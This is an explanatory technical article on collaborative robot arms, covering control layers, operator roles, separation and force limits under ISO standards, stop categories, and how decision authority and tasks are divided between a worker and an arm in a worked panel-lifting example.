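# Interpretable Decisions and Operator Intervention in Collaborative Robots

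## Collaborative robots and their operators

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm that can work close to people without a fence around it. Most factory robots move with enough force to kill and cannot detect people nearby, so plants keep people out of reach while the robots run. Cobots are usually lighter and slower, and they have sensors that detect contact. An operator can often teach a cobot a movement by guiding its arm by hand. Plants like cobots because they can set one up quickly and later move it to another job. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, argue that a lack of robust, adaptive and easy-to-instruct control software now limits cobots' usefulness more than their mechanics do.

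Collaborative robots (cobots) are still a minority, at 10.5% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, according to *How Robots Work Alongside Humans* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. For 2025, the IFR reports more than 600,000 new industrial robots of all kinds in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, but gives no cobot share. If the 2023 share held, a little over 60,000 of them would be cobots. These figures count robot arms and are at best a rough guide to how many people work alongside them, because a plant can put a cobot in a cage or remove the fence around a heavy robot if it adds enough sensors.

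Safety depends on the whole collaborative application, not just the arm. A collaborative application is a robot installation in which a person and a moving robot share a workspace during operation. The same arm poses a different hazard when it carries a blade instead of a padded gripper, or moves at head height instead of waist height. For this reason, IFR distinguishes "cobots by design" from "collaborative applications". Its remark elsewhere that cobots mostly need no additional safety measures therefore seems too lenient, since the need for such measures depends on the application.

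### Degrees of collaboration

IFR's *What Are Cobots?* describes several levels of collaboration between people and robots. In coexistence, the person and robot work without a fence between them but keep to separate workspaces. In sequential collaboration, they share a workspace and take turns in it. In cooperation, they work on a shared task at the same time, and in what IFR calls responsive collaboration, the robot also adapts to the person's movements in real time. None of these levels strictly requires contact, but the most demanding case is physical collaboration, in which the person and robot push on each other or on the same object.

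Bütepage and Kragic (2017), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, classify joint work by how much each partner's actions depend on the other's, rather than by floor space. By their definition, partners who cooperate divide the job and then work independently on their parts, while partners who collaborate keep adjusting to each other. In their example, two cooks cooperate when one makes the sauce and the other prepares the vegetables, and they collaborate when one cuts extra onions because the other will need them. Bütepage and Kragic add that researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

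Even "coexistence" is defined differently from source to source, so anyone comparing studies has to check each definition. *Heavy Duty Robots Become Team Players*, from the trade fair automatica, uses the term for neighbouring areas with no common workspace. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, applies it to people and robots who share a workspace but work independently or in turn. For questions of control, it is more useful to ask whether a person's next move depends on the robot's, because that person has to know something about the robot's move in advance.

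Most installations sit low on the ladder. In IFR's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020), the federation's members named side-by-side work in sequence as the most common use, and EU-OSHA, citing IFR, gives much the same picture. Closer work does exist. DGUV, in *Collaborative Robots (COBOTS)*, describes a robot that lifts and positions a heavy workpiece while a worker welds light iron hooks to it, close enough that the two may touch. (DGUV is the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers.)

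In a slightly more demanding case than DGUV's, a worker and a robot arm lift a 12 kg panel, 1.2 metres long, from a rack, carry it to a frame and align it. The arm then holds the panel in place while the worker drives the screws. The arm has a force sensor at its wrist and cameras on the workspace, and it adapts to the worker's pace and grip. It is strong enough to hold the panel alone, which it must do once the worker reaches for the screwdriver.

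The panel weighs about 118 newtons. If each partner holds one end like a simple support, each carries 59. The worker's share in general is

F = W · b / (a + b),

where W is the panel's weight, a is the distance from the worker's hands to the centre of the panel and b is the distance from the gripper to the centre. Suppose the worker slides both hands 20 cm inwards to get a better hold. Now a is 0.4 m and b is still 0.6 m, so the worker carries about 71 newtons and the arm about 47. The force at the arm's wrist has dropped by 12 newtons although the worker did not mean to tell the arm anything. A deliberate attempt to lift the panel higher could produce the same reading.

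### The layers of control

A collaborative robot runs several control processes at once, at very different rates. The rates below are typical orders of magnitude, and products differ. The last column shows how far the arm travels between updates at 250 millimetres a second, a moderate speed for work beside a person.

| Layer | What it settles | Typical interval | Travel at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
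| Safety functions and force control | Whether motion may continue; how hard the arm pushes | One to a few milliseconds | Up to about 1 mm |
| Policy | The next movement | 30 to 300 milliseconds | 8 to 75 mm |
| Task planning | Which step comes next and who does it | One to several seconds | 250 mm or more |

Safety functions monitor quantities such as speed, contact force and distance to the person. If any quantity passes its limit, they automatically trigger a protective stop, as distinct from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand. Force control runs at a similar speed. Its most common form in shared work is impedance control, which makes the arm respond to a push like a spring, damper and mass whose values an engineer chooses. With a spring stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the 12-newton change from the worker's new grip would shift the arm by about 2.4 cm.

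The policy is the rule or trained model that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. It may be a few lines of hand-written logic or a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Task planning sits above the policy and sets the order of the steps and who does each one. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes a further layer that translates such plans into commands for the fast controllers below. The boundaries between these layers are not fixed. Kube and colleagues distinguish models that output motor commands, models that output plans, and integrated models that do both.

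A person needs roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second to react to a simple, expected signal, and longer when surprised. In that time the arm covers 5 or 6 centimetres and the force controller may have run 200 times. The worker therefore can't supervise force control as it happens, although they can feel its results through the panel, so someone must set its limits beforehand. The worker can supervise a change of plan, because a few seconds are enough to read a display or say a word.

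"Adaptive" can mean two things. A robot's behaviour may change with the person or the task while its policy stays fixed. When a worker slows down, for example, the sensors detect it and the same policy produces a slower movement. Or the policy itself may change, because someone retrains it or because it learns during use. Kube and colleagues propose a five-step hierarchy of control methods. The first step is fixed trajectories, and the second allows limited adjustment through sensors and parameters. The third is models learned for one narrow task, and the fourth is broadly pretrained models that engineers can tune with little effort. The fifth is adaptation during operation without manual tuning, which they consider still out of reach. They checked 324 manipulation models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them.

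Safety functions should adapt, if at all, only by fixed rules that an engineer has tested. For example, one may lower the speed limit as a person comes closer. Force control can vary its stiffness in the same way. The policy and the planner can also adapt by changing the rules themselves, which affects what the worker can learn from practice. If the policy is fixed, the worker learns how the arm will respond, but an update can suddenly make that experience wrong. In an intermediate case, an arm with a fixed policy might keep a running estimate of each worker's preferred pace, so that the same push gets a faster response on Friday than it did on Monday. An engineer would say the policy had not changed, but the worker would have good reason to disagree.

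### What it means to understand the robot

Gebellí, Ros and colleagues note in *Co-designing Explainable Robots* that definitions of transparency and explainability vary between publications. IEEE P7001, a standard they cite, treats explainability as transparency for non-experts. Gebellí and colleagues instead use transparency to mean showing what the robot is doing, and explainability to mean showing how and why it does it.

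The panel example shows how transparency, interpretability, explanation and faithfulness differ. Suppose the arm slows down just before it reaches the frame. Transparency concerns what information is disclosed, for example by a light showing that a speed limit is active. The decision is interpretable if a person can tell from the decision process itself how it was reached, as with a written rule that halves the speed whenever the panel tilts by more than three degrees. An explanation is an account that someone receives, such as a line on a screen that gives the tilt as the reason. If a camera dropout caused the slowdown, that explanation is plausible but wrong. It lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what caused the action.

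Legibility is how early and how reliably an observer can infer the robot's goal from its motion, in this case which edge of the frame the arm is heading for. It needs no text or display. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, distinguish it from predictability, which is how well the motion matches the expectations of an observer who already knows the goal. The two can conflict. An arm that swings wide to make its target obvious is more legible but less predictable. Gebellí and colleagues use "legibility" more broadly, for any measure that makes the robot easier to understand during use, as distinct from information given beforehand, such as training, or afterwards on request.

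The timing of an explanation matters a great deal when a person and a robot are holding the same panel. An explanation given on request may help someone find out why an earlier lift went badly, but it comes too late for the lift in progress. In their review, Lagomarsino and colleagues argue that good collaboration does not require every stage of the robot's processing to be interpretable, as long as the feedback a person receives matches their expectations and takes little effort to absorb. This is probably right for a worker in the middle of a lift, but it is less convincing for someone who must find out why the arm let go. The review also leaves out low-level control, the layer whose effects the worker feels most directly.

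### The operator's positions

An operator is a person who works with or supervises the robot and is authorized to command it. Anyone else within its reach is a bystander. A person can switch between these roles during the day, and people can have different roles around the same robot. When Gebellí and colleagues tested a prototype in a geriatric unit for four hours a day over seven days, nurses gave it delivery tasks, a researcher drove it by remote control, and patients encountered it in their rooms.

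The worker carrying the panel with the arm is a hands-on partner and has both hands full. They need to know which way the arm will move next, how much of the load it carries, and whether it is about to let go. A screen behind them or a stop button three steps away is of little use. They need to be able to intervene without letting go, by pushing, resisting, speaking, or perhaps using a pedal. They also need to know beforehand what a stop does to the load, since an arm that releases its end leaves them holding up to 118 newtons.

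A supervisor works at a distance and may watch several robots. Supervisors need to know which step each robot has reached, what comes next and what has gone wrong, and this information changes more slowly than what a hands-on partner needs. They must be able to pause a task, reorder its steps or reassign a step to a person. They can also read a sentence of explanation, which a hands-on partner mostly can't.

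A remote operator gets all information through cameras and a network, with no sense of touch. The operator therefore needs to know how delayed the video is and who is standing near the arm, as well as the state of the task. The operator must be able to take over, and everyone on site must know when this has happened. The term for control passing between robot and person is "transfer of control"; "handover" is better kept for passing objects.

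Bystanders have no authority to direct the robot's work, but it can hurt them. They need to be able to tell, without training, whether the robot is live and how far it can reach. They also need room to get away and an emergency stop that anyone may press. Pagliarani and colleagues include bystanders when they define trustworthiness as the extent to which a robot supports appropriate reliance. They distinguish trustworthiness from trust, which is what a person feels and may be misplaced.

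To decide which situations to explain first, Gebellí and colleagues score each from 0 to 5 for how often it is likely to happen and how serious the confusion would be, then average the two. This ranks a frequent nuisance (5 and 1) level with a rare but dangerous misunderstanding (1 and 5). They also allow other formulas, including the maximum of the two scores. The maximum raises both cases from 3 to 5, which puts the dangerous misunderstanding above a moderate problem that comes up fairly often (4 and 3), whereas the average puts it below. The maximum seems better for an arm that holds up half a panel, even though it also moves the frequent nuisance up.

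### Three questions about the panel

A role is the part a partner plays, such as leader or follower. Roles can switch within seconds, so the arm may lead the lift and the worker may lead the alignment. Authority is the right to decide something and have the decision carried out, even if the other partner objects. A follower can have authority, as when the worker lets the arm set the pace but can halt the lift at any point. Bütepage and Kragic argue that equal roles make joint work more efficient and less mentally tiring. But equal partners can pull a panel in two directions, and the robot then needs a rule, which engineers call arbitration, for combining the worker's input with its own plan or choosing between them.

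The second question is how well the worker can predict the arm's next move. Suppose the arm pauses 10 cm from the frame. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. These can look identical to the worker but call for different responses. For example, the worker should go ahead if the arm is yielding, but not if it has failed.

An intervention is any act by which a person changes the robot's behaviour during operation, such as a push, a spoken correction, a takeover or a stop. Which of these a worker can use depends on the time available. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second covers the last 10 cm in 0.4 seconds. A push on the panel can take effect in that time if the controller yields to it, but a spoken "left a bit" will barely be finished.

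## Stopping the robot in time

Some protection has to work even when the operator misreads the robot, looks away or doesn't know the controls. In 1981 a robot arm in a Japanese plant crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over the safety fence to repair it. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), opening the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues didn't know this and could only watch until someone shut the robot down. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed the safety rail around a robot to clear away scrap metal, and the robot's rear end crushed him against a steel pole. He had completed a week of robot training three weeks earlier, but apparently thought the rear end was harmless. According to Plant Engineering's *Identify and mitigate robotic hazards*, a device that senses people might have saved him.

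### How quickly a person can press stop

*Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* gives average reaction times of 250 milliseconds for a signal people see, 170 for one they hear and 150 for one they feel. These times are for simple, expected signals and cover only the time until the response starts. A worker beside a robot also has to judge whether a movement is wrong, and most of the movements they see are fine.

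*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides the response into perceiving, deciding and moving. Perceiving typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and less if the stimulus is strong. The model treats the decision as a choice of whether to press the stop button, in which a worker can err by ignoring a real threat or by stopping a safe movement. Workers whose false alarms hold up the line will probably let the arm keep moving next time until they have clearer evidence of danger.

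*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* measured how far a slow arm ran past its expected stopping point before a person pressed the stop button, and how often people failed to respond. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, modelled the same overrun and recommended a top speed of 17 cm/s for work near robots without dead-man switches, which stop the robot when a person lets go. The American standard recommended 25 cm/s. Beauchamp assumed that nobody would come closer to the arm than 20 to 30 cm. An arm crosses that gap in 1.2 to 1.8 seconds at 17 cm/s, and in 0.8 to 1.2 seconds at 25 cm/s. One second is therefore a plausible working figure for the time a person needs to notice, understand and press stop, but the lower recommended speed implies that some people need longer.

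Assigning someone only to watch the robot may not be enough. *Somatic Safety* (2025) transcribes a scene from a workshop with dancers and robot arms, in which a woman watched one arm intently with her hand over a red stop button. She pressed it when the arm came close to a dancer's thigh, nine seconds after the dancer had drawn in both arms, perhaps to fend off the robot. One participant, who had practised quite a bit, still found it "really hard to see the consequences of what might happen". The group then discussed whether an expert in robotics or in dance should hold the button. This is a single anecdote, and nobody was hurt, but the difficulty lay in foreseeing the robot's movement, which pressing the button faster would not have solved.

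### Speed and separation monitoring

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to be at rest before anyone can reach it. The required distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) takes this formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. S is the shortest permissible distance between a person and "any moving hazardous part of the robot system". Suppose a person walks towards the panel-carrying arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds.

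| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel until the arm is at rest | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | The arm's travel before braking begins | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The arm's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can enter the sensing field undetected; errors in the person's and the robot's measured positions | Assumed | 0.20 m |
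| S | Total | | 1.09 m |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the total. It depends on how long the robot takes to react and brake, because the person keeps walking during that time.

Suppose the arm starts to brake only after a worker notices the danger, understands it and presses a button, which takes one second. In that time the arm travels 1.0 m, about as far as many cobots can reach. Replacing the 0.1-second reaction time in the table with one second raises S_h to 2.08 m and the total to 3.43 m. Few workstations have that much room. This is one reason safety standards treat the emergency stop as a supplement to automatic protection. A worker can need even longer to take over a task in progress.

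The formula is still current and appears in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, part of the main international safety standard for industrial robots, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is a default for systems that don't measure how fast people move. The same speed appears in ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026). ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, which would lengthen the distance in the example to 1.25 m. A person who runs or lunges can exceed both speeds, so the calculated distance protects people only if they move no faster than the speed it assumes.

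Such results also depend heavily on the braking figures. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of only 0.236 m for an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds, before adding the person's position error and the intrusion allowance. That looks too short, because it assumes a braking distance of 5 cm, whereas an arm slowing at a constant rate from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm. Using 25 cm raises the separation distance to about 0.44 m.

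The same formula can give the highest permitted speed at a given distance. With even braking, as in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), it becomes

v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − A)) − aT − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, a is the arm's deceleration, T is its reaction time and A is the 0.20 m allowance. With the values above (a is about 3.3 m/s²), the arm may move at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.09 m away, 0.58 m/s at 0.75 m and 0.23 m/s at half a metre. At 0.36 m it has to stand still, because the person could cover 16 cm before the system reacted and the allowance takes up the rest.

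Factories often use a simpler scheme. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, runs slowly or stops. In the cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field, and between the two boundaries its speed rises linearly with distance. For the panel arm, a linear increase from standstill at 0.36 m to full speed at 1.09 m would always keep it at or slightly below the permitted speed, which would be safe but waste a little time.

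Better sensing allows people to come closer to the robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites methods that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. These methods can keep the robot moving with a person about 0.2 m away, but only if sensors measure the person's pose continuously. That condition fails if the person's body hides a hand from the camera.

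None of this helps the worker carrying the panel. The gripper is 1.2 m from their hands, or 1.0 m after they slide their hands inwards, which is less than 1.09 m. More importantly, the panel moves with the arm and can hurt someone, so the relevant distance is zero. Separation monitoring can protect a bystander who approaches the pair, but the worker needs protection that still works during contact.

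### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. ISO's rules distinguish two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, as when the arm bumps the worker's shoulder. In quasi-static contact, something holds the body part in place, as when the panel presses a hand against the frame. Quasi-static contact is more dangerous because the force can persist until the robot backs off or someone frees the hand.

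The limits come from tests of how much load the body tolerates. Researchers usually estimate them from controlled impacts or slow compression, according to Pagliarani and colleagues. ISO/TS 15066 used pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body, and the 2025 standard keeps its values. Pain usually starts well before lasting injury, so a limit based on pain leaves some margin. But the limits reflect the people and conditions tested. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that acceptable limits depend on the user and the setting, and give the extreme example of a robot working near a premature infant's head.

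An engineer then has to find out how hard a particular robot will hit. A simple model treats the body region as a spring and assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k) gives

F = v · √(kμ), with μ = m_H · m_R / (m_H + m_R),

where v is the relative speed, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body region and the robot. Take 40 kg and 25 newtons per millimetre for a chest, and an effective mass of 10 kg for the arm. At 0.5 m/s the peak force is about 224 newtons. If the arm also carries the 12 kg panel and all of that mass counts, the force rises to about 298 newtons. Under a limit of 280 newtons, which *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses for comparison in its collision tests, the empty arm passes and the loaded arm fails. The highest permitted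 speed drops from 0.63 to 0.47 m/s when the arm picks up the panel.

Such a calculation is only a start. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports 2,250 collisions with two cobots and a traditional industrial robot, at varying speeds, impact directions, safety settings and robot reactions to contact. It compares the results with ISO/TS 15066's simplified model. Adding the stiffness and thickness of the robot's padding improved the predictions of impact force, but the paper still calls measurements at the actual workplace indispensable.

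Contact sensors can also respond differently to gentle and dangerous collisions. The skin in *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity* has thresholds that depend on the arm's speed or effective mass, so that light contact interrupts the work less often. Its slowest reaction took 0.29 seconds, but when reactions took longer than 0.2 seconds, the estimated force averaged only 60 newtons. The estimates come from a formula, so the comparison with 280 newtons needs the same caution as the panel example.

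Force limits do not cover several hazards. A panel edge a few millimetres wide concentrates a modest force into a high pressure, so the standard also limits pressure. A blade or screwdriver bit can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that contact with sharp objects or tools needs separate criteria, as do heat, electricity and chemicals. The load can also fall on someone even when the arm has worked correctly.

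People can also hurt themselves by flinching. A startled worker may jerk their head towards the arm or let go of the panel, even if the arm never touches them. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) related such involuntary movements to a robot arm's speed and distance. The arm approached 29 participants who were occupied with a tablet, while a camera recorded their reactions. Its closest approach ranged from 25 cm to zero, and its slowest speed was 0.25 m/s, which the researchers expected to cause few involuntary movements.

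### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators, the firms that build robots into working installations. Hartmann and colleagues compared the 2025 edition clause by clause with the 2011 edition it replaced. The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". It also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a formerly separate document that integrators had to combine with the main standard for nearly a decade.

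The separation formula from ISO/TS 15066 is now binding. The force and pressure values remain in an informative annex, but the binding text refers to them and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. Integrators must also assess contact with the face and head specifically. The instruction handbook must list effective masses and contact areas for force-limited applications, and stopping distances and the number of people the system covers for separation monitoring.

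The two new safety functions that matter most for the panel arm limit how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. The 0.3 seconds in the separation example is safe only if it still holds when the arm is stretched out with 12 kg in its gripper. Manufacturers of robots without these functions must measure stopping performance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension.

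The edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 mm/s. Everything else is Class II, and its safety functions have to meet reliability level "d" instead of "b" on a scale from "a" to "e", where "e" is the strictest. An arm that can hold the 118-newton panel alone falls into Class II.

Manufacturers and integrators now also have to assess cyber threats, since an intruder who changes a speed limit or switches off a safety function can cause physical harm. Hartmann and colleagues expect the added measurement and paperwork to raise engineering costs, which they think may slow the use of cobots where close collaboration isn't strictly necessary. Slower adoption may matter little where a fence would keep workers safe.

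### Cutting power and holding still

"Stop" can mean several things for a machine. IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes it under control and leaves the power on.

The category describes how the machine stops, and is separate from whether a sensor or a person triggers the stop.

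A Category 0 stop is attractive because it needs no working software, but it is not necessarily the quickest way to bring an arm to rest. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) allowed 400 milliseconds for a stop by power cut. When the system instead used a control loop to hold the arm in its last position, the average stop took less than 86 milliseconds. The paper concludes that the system can guarantee a stop before a collision, which goes too far, because an average does not show how long the slowest stop took.

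Cutting the power to an arm that holds half a panel can make the joints sag unless brakes lock them, and can make the gripper lose its hold, for example if it works by suction. The 2025 standard requires the arm to hold a safe position during a power failure, and it has separate requirements for grippers. But if the panel has trapped the worker's hand against the frame, an arm that locks in place keeps it there. The worker then needs a way to push the arm back without power, or someone else who knows how to release it.

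A two-legged robot can't rely on brakes, because it falls if it stops balancing. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". Ordinary machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid needs working motors and software to stay safe. A sudden stop can topple the robot. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

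Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 metre test cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which moved small cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side, and certified safety equipment processed its signal and sent the stop command by radio. The robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a stable stand. They give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole sequence, which appears to assume the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the radio link takes the full 192 milliseconds that its watchdog timer allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

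At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.76 m during a delay of 1.1 seconds and about 2 m during a delay of 1.3 seconds. Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side, and neither includes any distance the robot walks towards the person.

The team also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. But with only twelve trials, the true failure rate could be about one in five even though the robot never fell. Ding and colleagues do not claim certification for the complete system. They tentatively liken the humanoid's halt to Category 1, although Category 2 seems closer as long as the motors keep running to hold the robot upright.

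ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for any industrial mobile robot that can fall over when it loses power, including four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots. ZDNet Korea reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish around May 2028. The more than 120 experts involved, from 17 countries, chose this scope because they could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. The scope is sensible because the hazard comes from balancing, not from a humanoid shape. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Until at least 2028, companies that want humanoids near workers will have to make their safety case without a dedicated standard.

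### When the robot loses permission to continue

A robot may also have to stop because it no longer has permission to continue. For instance, a supervisor may revoke a task when a worker and a robot arm are halfway through carrying a panel from a rack to a frame. The arm is working properly and nobody is in danger, but an instant stop could leave the worker holding up the panel.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that engineers define approved exit states for such cases in advance. An exit state is the condition the robot must reach once someone withdraws its authorization. The robot might return the panel to the rack if it and the worker have only just lifted it, or hold the panel against the frame if the worker has already driven the first screw. Between those points, the arm might stand still and keep supporting its share of the weight until the worker is ready. Some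 plants may already have usable exits in their control standards, such as PackML, which defines common operating states for packaging machines. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these exits cover every stage of the action.

Engineers can test the plan by withdrawing authorization at random moments and comparing the robot's movements with the approved exit. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, who approved the exit and what authority the robot had in the meantime. The last item is the hardest because an arm carrying the panel back to the rack is still moving after it has lost permission to do the task, so someone must have authorized the exit itself. A protective stop must still override the exit if a person gets in the way.

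### What injury records show

The available records suggest that robots hurt people mainly by hitting them or trapping them against something. According to Plant Engineering, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists collisions and crushing as separate types of robot accident. The causes OSHA names include faulty programming, control failures, unauthorized entry and carelessness that comes with familiarity. These categories do not show how often each occurs.

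*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites an analysis of OSHA injury data in which severe finger injuries, including amputations, were common in accidents with stationary robots. Pinching and pinning were among the most frequent mechanisms, which fits the concern about quasi-static contact. In the panel task, the riskiest moment may well be the slow final alignment, when the worker's fingers are between the panel and the frame.

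*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator. Manufacturing accounted for 355 (96%), but it also used 89% of the country's industrial robots, so its share mostly reflects where the robots are. The study adds that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as OECD countries. That comparison doesn't show that Korean installations are more dangerous, because it doesn't account for the number of robots or, better, the hours people spend near them.

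According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, US severe-injury reports contain employers' accounts of amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions from 32 of 54 states and territories. A bruise from a cobot is not included, even if the force was well above the permitted limit. The reports are therefore least informative about milder injuries, the worst that force limiting is meant to allow. They also omit close calls and successful stops.

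Neither the Korean total nor the finger-injury finding separates collaborative applications from fenced cells. The Korean data also end in 2019, before companies began their recent factory trials of humanoids. An employer may report that a worker reached into the machine, but the report can rarely establish what the worker expected the robot to do.

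## Dividing tasks and decision authority

Safety functions determine whether the arm may move, but not who decides what it does. In a shared task, someone has to decide who does each step, how they do it, what happens when the operator and robot disagree, and when to stop.

### Four rights

The partner with the right to assign work decides who does each step, and the partner with the right to choose the method decides how to do it, including the order, speed and grip. The right to override lets one partner replace a decision the other has already made. The right to stop is narrower because it ends a movement without replacing it, so a worker who can only stop the arm can prevent a bad lift but can't correct it.

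Different people can hold these rights. A supervisor may assign the panel job to a worker and an arm, the worker may choose the pace, and a bystander may be able only to stop the arm. An engineer therefore needs a more specific requirement than "the human stays in control."

*A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Crowley, Coutaz and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to share authority. In a strict hierarchy, one partner can overrule the other, as in an aircraft crew. Partners can also divide authority by subject, so that each has primary authority in one area and may accept delegated tasks in others. In the third arrangement, both can start tasks as they see fit, as football players do. The panel job probably needs a mixture of the first two. The arm can decide how to balance its end of the load and the worker can decide where the panel goes, with the worker's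 decision prevailing if the two conflict. The third arrangement suits the job poorly because either partner could start the next step while the other is still busy with the last one.

Crowley and colleagues also note that getting a machine to understand a person's explanation of the limits on the machine's authority is still an open problem. For now, an engineer has to write those limits down before the lift.

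### An authority table for the panel

The table shows one workable division, which stays fixed even when the lead passes from one partner to the other.

| Command | Worker at the panel | Supervisor | Arm's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the lift | Yes, with both hands on the panel | May release the job, but not start the motion | No |
| Pause and hold the load | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resume | Yes | No | No |
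| Change the order of steps | Yes, if the new order is feasible | Yes, before the lift | May propose |
| Slow down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed up | Yes, up to the safety limit | No | Only back to the worker's setting |
| Overrule a refusal by the plan | Yes | Yes, before the lift | No |

Safety functions override every entry in the table. If the worker asks for 400 millimetres a second and the limit is 250, the arm moves at 250. Nobody can cancel a protective stop with a command; someone has to remove its cause before the worker can restart the arm. Anyone may press the emergency stop. The law also has rules on which control takes priority, and a plant's own table can't change them.

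Anyone may make the arm do less, but while the worker's hands are on the panel, only the worker may make it do more, because they can feel the load and would bear the consequences. Opening the gripper to release the panel can leave the worker with the whole load, so the arm should treat a release command as strictly as a command to speed up, even though releasing looks like doing less.

### How a robot computes an allocation

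Allocation methods usually give each pairing of a step and a partner a cost, then look for the cheapest combination. The cost can include capability, time, fatigue and preference. A simple version for the worker is

c = t + 50 · F · e − p,

where t is the time the step takes in seconds, F is the worker's estimated fatigue from 0 to 1, e is the effort of the step from 0 to 1, and p is a bonus for a step the worker has asked to keep. The 50 converts fatigue into seconds, and an engineer has to choose it. For the arm, the cost is just the time, or infinity if it can't do the step.

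Lifting the panel takes both partners, but three other steps need only one: fetching a box of brackets before the lift, driving the screws, and checking the seam afterwards. The worker has asked to keep the fetching because they like the walk, so assigning it to them earns a bonus of 5.

| Step | Worker's time and effort | Worker's cost at F = 0.2 | Worker's cost at F = 0.5 | Arm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
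| Fetch the brackets | 20 s, 1.0 | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Drive the screws | 40 s, 0.4 | 44 | 50 | Can't do it while holding the panel |
| Check the seam | 15 s, 0.2 | 17 | 20 | 25 |

In the morning the worker does all three steps. Once the fatigue estimate passes 0.4, the arm scores better on fetching and takes it over. The three steps then take 90 seconds in sequence instead of 75. The extra time may be worth it to spare the worker's back, but the switch depends on the chosen fatigue weight of 50. With a weight of 20, fetching would stay with the worker even at maximum fatigue.

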